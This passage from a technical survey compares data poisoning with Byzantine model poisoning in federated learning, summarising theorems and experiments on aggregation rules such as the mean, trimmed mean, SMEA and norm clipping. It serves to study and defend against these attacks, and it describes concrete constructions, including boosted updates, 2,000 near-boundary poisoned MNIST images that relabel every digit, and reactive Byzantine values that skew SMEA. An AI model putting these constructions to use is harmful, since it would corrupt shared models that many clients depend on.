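The theorem puts no limit on the size of the dataset either. For linear regression, the attacker can succeed with a single example, but the size of its input grows in proportion to the number of clients, and its label grows with the square of that number. If inputs must be of ordinary size, the number of examples the attacker needs grows with the square of the number of clients. The equivalence would therefore fail under a cap on how much data each client can use, such as the one Shejwalkar and colleagues tested.

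Ordinary federated learning is the limiting case in which β is so large that every local model must equal w. In the example above, the attacker needs more poisoned data to match a model-poisoning attack as β grows and the system becomes less personalised.

The theorem compares only where training ends, so it doesn't capture the full effect of a single boosted update. If an attacker boosts once in round 100 and then behaves honestly, training on a convex problem with a single best model returns to that model, as it would with an honest dataset. The equivalence holds, but it leaves out the damaged model that clients receive in round 101. It also leaves out lasting damage from one boosted update, because convexity rules that out. The 2018 backdoors lasted because further training doesn't have to return a neural network to its earlier state.

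### Relabelling every digit with 2,000 images

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the conversion on a linear classifier for the MNIST digits. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted the model to label every zero as a one, every one as a two, and so on, with nines labelled as zeros.

They started with an attack on the updates. In each round, the attacker estimates the other clients' combined gradient from the last movement of the global model, much as the Bhagoji attacker did, and sends the update that would move the global model to the attacker's target. They then used this attack to produce a fixed malicious model, and used that model to create poisoned data. Labelling random images would have required too many images, so they generated images near the boundary where the malicious model assigns equal probability to all ten labels. The labels of such images reveal the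 most about where the boundaries between classes lie.

With 2,000 of these images, a third as many as one honest client held, the attacker achieved the complete relabelling without boosting and while following the protocol. The label-flipping attacks of 2020 achieved far less with so little data. However, the images were not pictures of digits, and some of their pixel values were outside the permitted range. A version restricted to valid pixel values worked equally well but needed much more data.

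The proposed defence removes the square from the penalty, leaving β‖w − θ_i‖. The gradient of this penalty is never longer than β, however far the client's model is from w. In the running example, the nine honest clients each pull w towards +0.1 with strength β, and the attacker pulls the other way with strength at most β, so w stays at +0.1. The attack on the updates took over the digit classifier under the squared penalty but failed under the new one. The new penalty works much like norm clipping with a limit of β, and it restrains an extreme local model whether the attacker made it up or trained it on poisoned data.

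### The plain mean under label poisoning

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about poisoned data by assuming a more limited attacker. Their poisoned clients follow the protocol and hold as many examples as every other client. They can change any number of labels but can't alter the inputs, so the attacker can't add extra data or create extreme images.

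Such an attacker can't move the mean very far. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient. If f of n clients are poisoned, the mean of all the gradients differs from the honest average by at most (f/n)A. In the running example, a client with the worst possible data sent −0.5 while the honest clients sent +0.1, so A = 0.6 and the mean is off by 0.06.

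Robust rules can ignore honest clients with unusual data, as Krum did in the test with Southwest planes. Suppose only one of ten clients has pictures of sevens. For a parameter that helps the model recognise sevens, that client sends +1.0, while the other nine each send −0.05 because they have no sevens. The mean is +0.055, which slowly teaches the model sevens, but the median is −0.05, which makes the model worse at them even though nobody is attacking. The guarantees for robust rules therefore depend on D, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient.

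Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over training. For the mean, the part of the error that further training can't remove is of order (f/n)²A². They also prove that no algorithm that treats clients interchangeably can guarantee an error below order (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and D². When clients' data differ enough, A and D are of similar size, so the mean's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for such algorithms. They show that A and D are of similar size for a simple linear classifier when each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has and all clients' inputs are of similar size.

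The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2f/n)². This factor is about 1.6 when one client in ten is poisoned and 25 when four in ten are. Both bounds are upper bounds with constants left out, so they don't prove that the trimmed mean always does worse.

The experiments used ten clients, one of which relabelled every digit b as 9 − b or gave each image the label that the current model found least likely. The results depended on how the data were divided:

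| Division of the data | Linear classifier, MNIST | Neural networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly at random | Mean clearly the worst | Most rules, including the mean, close to the result without an attack |
| Moderately uneven | Two filtering rules, FABA and LFighter, the best | Mean among the best |
| One class per client | Mean the best | Mean the best, trimmed mean fails |

The last row is an odd test because, with ten classes and ten clients, the poisoned client held every training example of one class, so no rule could have learned that class correctly. All the rules did worse than training without an attack. In further tests that varied the division of data more gradually, the mean again did best only when the division was very uneven.

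A client that chooses its own update can make A arbitrarily large, so the bound (f/n)A no longer limits the error. Although the mean is close to the best available rule against false labels when clients' data differ widely, a single boosted update can move it anywhere. Norm clipping restores a bound by limiting every update to length τ. Honest and malicious updates are then at most 2τ apart, so the mean is off by at most 2τf/n.

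### Similar guarantees for training error

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defences against Byzantine clients are excessive if attackers can only poison data. They allow poisoned clients to hold any examples. With a squared-error loss, an extreme example produces an extreme gradient, so the plain mean is unsafe and the server needs a robust rule.

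They measure how far the average loss on the honest clients' data ends up above its minimum. With f poisoned clients among n, they prove that no algorithm of the usual kind, in which clients report gradients, can guarantee less than order

(f/n) × ζ²/μ.

Here ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. The constant μ comes from a condition, weaker than strong convexity, that requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is well above its minimum.

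The trimmed mean keeps the error to the same order even against Byzantine clients, if honest clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. The two attackers can therefore force errors that grow in the same way with the share of bad clients and the differences between honest ones.

The reason is that ordinary-looking data can cause as much error as anything else an attacker could send. Suppose ten clients each hold one number, nine hold 0 and one holds 1. One of the ten is bad, and the server has to estimate the average of the nine honest numbers. If the client with the 1 is bad, the right answer is 0, and if a client with a 0 is bad, it is 1/9. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 1/18 in one of them, even though the bad client sent a number that an honest client could have sent.

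The two bounds are of the same order, but their constants differ widely. With one bad client in ten, the eventual error is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 ζ²/μ against Byzantine clients, while the proven lower bound on the worst-case error under data poisoning is about 0.03 ζ²/μ. The true worst cases could be equal or differ by a factor of more than 100.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider an attacker who corrupts b of the m examples at every client. This adds an error of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² measures how much the gradients vary across one client's examples. If clients differ from each other more than the examples within each client do, an attacker does more harm by corrupting all the records at one hospital in ten than by corrupting a tenth of the records at every hospital.

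These results concern only untargeted attacks, and the paper lists the comparison for targeted attacks as an open problem.

### Sensitivity to one example

A model can fit the training data well and still do badly on new examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in performance, called the generalisation error, and found that it differs between the two kinds of attacker.

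They use a property called uniform stability. Training is ε-uniformly stable if, for every two honest training sets that differ in a single example and every possible test example, the expected losses of the models trained on the two sets differ by at most ε. A model that depends so little on any one example can't have relied much on memorising its training data, and the average generalisation error is at most ε.

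Their server uses a rule called SMEA. It looks at every possible group of n − f clients, finds the group whose gradients vary least and averages that group. For convex losses, bad clients add to ε an amount proportional to ηC²R, where C is the greatest length of an honest gradient and R is the number of rounds. The other factor depends on the attacker:

- Θ(f/(n − f)) for data poisoning, meaning that the worst case is of exactly this order.
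- Ω(√(f/(n − 2f))) for Byzantine clients, meaning that the worst case is at least of this order, when they make up at least a third of the clients.

The gap grows as the bad clients approach half of the total:

| Bad clients out of 100 | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

### Ten clients, four of them bad

In the construction behind the Byzantine result, suppose for example that n = 10 and f = 4. Three of the six honest clients always send +C and the other three send −C, so the honest average is 0. SMEA has to choose six clients. If it chose the six honest ones, the variance of their gradients would be C².

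The four Byzantine clients each send about 2.06C. The six closest values are now these four and two of the honest +C values, with a variance of only C²/4. The rule selects these six and returns their mean, (4 × 2.06C + 2C)/6, or about 1.71C. This result excludes all the honest clients on one side and is well above the +C sent by those on the other.

Data-poisoned clients can't send 2.06C, because no example produces a gradient longer than C. The most they can send in that direction is +C. The rule then selects from seven identical values and returns C.

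To make training unstable as well as biased, the Byzantine clients watch the honest messages. If one honest client's example changes from C to 0, that client's gradient shrinks slightly. The attackers detect this and start sending an enormous number, which the rule rejects, so it returns almost exactly 0. Changing one example therefore alters the server's result by about 1.71C in every round, and after R rounds the models trained with and without the change differ by about 1.71ηCR.

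Data-poisoned clients must fix their dataset before training, so they can't react in this way, but they can still exploit the rule's sensitivity. Suppose three clients send 0, −C and slightly less than +C, and one of them is poisoned. SMEA averages the two closest values, 0 and the positive one, and returns about +C/2. If one changed example moves the first client's gradient slightly below 0, SMEA instead averages that gradient with −C and returns about −C/2. For ten clients with four poisoned, Boudou and colleagues' upper bound limits the difference between the two runs to about 1.33C per round, plus a small term for the changed example.

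The Byzantine clients therefore have two advantages, larger values and the ability to react. Clipping every gradient to length C would remove only the first. The attackers could send +C in one run and −C in the other, and the rule's results would differ by 2C, still more than 1.33C. However, two vectors of length at most C can't differ by more than 2C, so clipping would keep the gap from growing past that limit as the attackers approach half of the clients.

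The proof assumes that the attackers can react, which requires them to see the honest clients' messages and recognise from them that a single example has changed. Few real attackers could do this, and secure aggregation would make it very difficult. The proof can still use such an attacker because uniform stability is a worst-case measure.

### How this fits with the earlier theorems

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Boudou and colleagues note that the 2022 equivalence concerns ordinary averaging, not robust rules. The 2024 result by Farhadkhani and colleagues assumes that honest clients draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set for the model to memorise. The two kinds of error also depend on different things. A low training error requires a roughly correct direction in each round, which ordinary-looking poisoned data can spoil about as badly as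 arbitrary vectors can. Stability requires that the result hardly changes when one example does, and poisoned data harms it less than arbitrary vectors do because poisoned gradients come from a fixed dataset and a smooth loss.

To show that the difference in stability affects results on new data, Boudou and colleagues construct a case in which the generalisation error equals the instability divided by 4(n − f), which is 24 with ten clients, four of them attackers. Each honest client has only one training example, so the construction proves that the gap can occur but doesn't show how large it would be for hospitals or phones with realistic amounts of data.

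They suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy. A client would commit to its dataset before training and then prove that each update came from it. This would prove much more than the proofs of length described earlier. A Byzantine client could then only poison its data, but the server would still need a robust rule to deal with that data.

The lower bound for Byzantine clients applies only when they make up at least a third of the total. SMEA chooses a group of n − f members. The attack works only if the f attackers and the honest clients on one side can fill that group by themselves, which requires f to be at least n/3. A lone attacker among ten clients would need eight honest clients to complete the group, and about half would have to come from the opposite side.

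For smaller shares of attackers, Boudou and colleagues prove only an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)) for Byzantine clients. They also ran a small numerical test with 15 clients, 1 to 7 of them bad, and five passes of training. The Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning at every share tested, including those below a third. They leave open whether the gap below a third is only a constant factor or grows as the share of attackers changes.

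That question matters most for large systems, where an attacker is likely to control far fewer than a third of the clients. If 0.01% of clients are bad, f/(n − f) is about 0.0001 and √(f/(n − f)) is about 0.01. Ignoring constants, Byzantine clients could add between one and a hundred times as much instability as poisoned data. In tests at low compromise rates, Shejwalkar and colleagues did find that chosen updates were more harmful, but mainly under plain averaging, where the 2017 proof already explains why.
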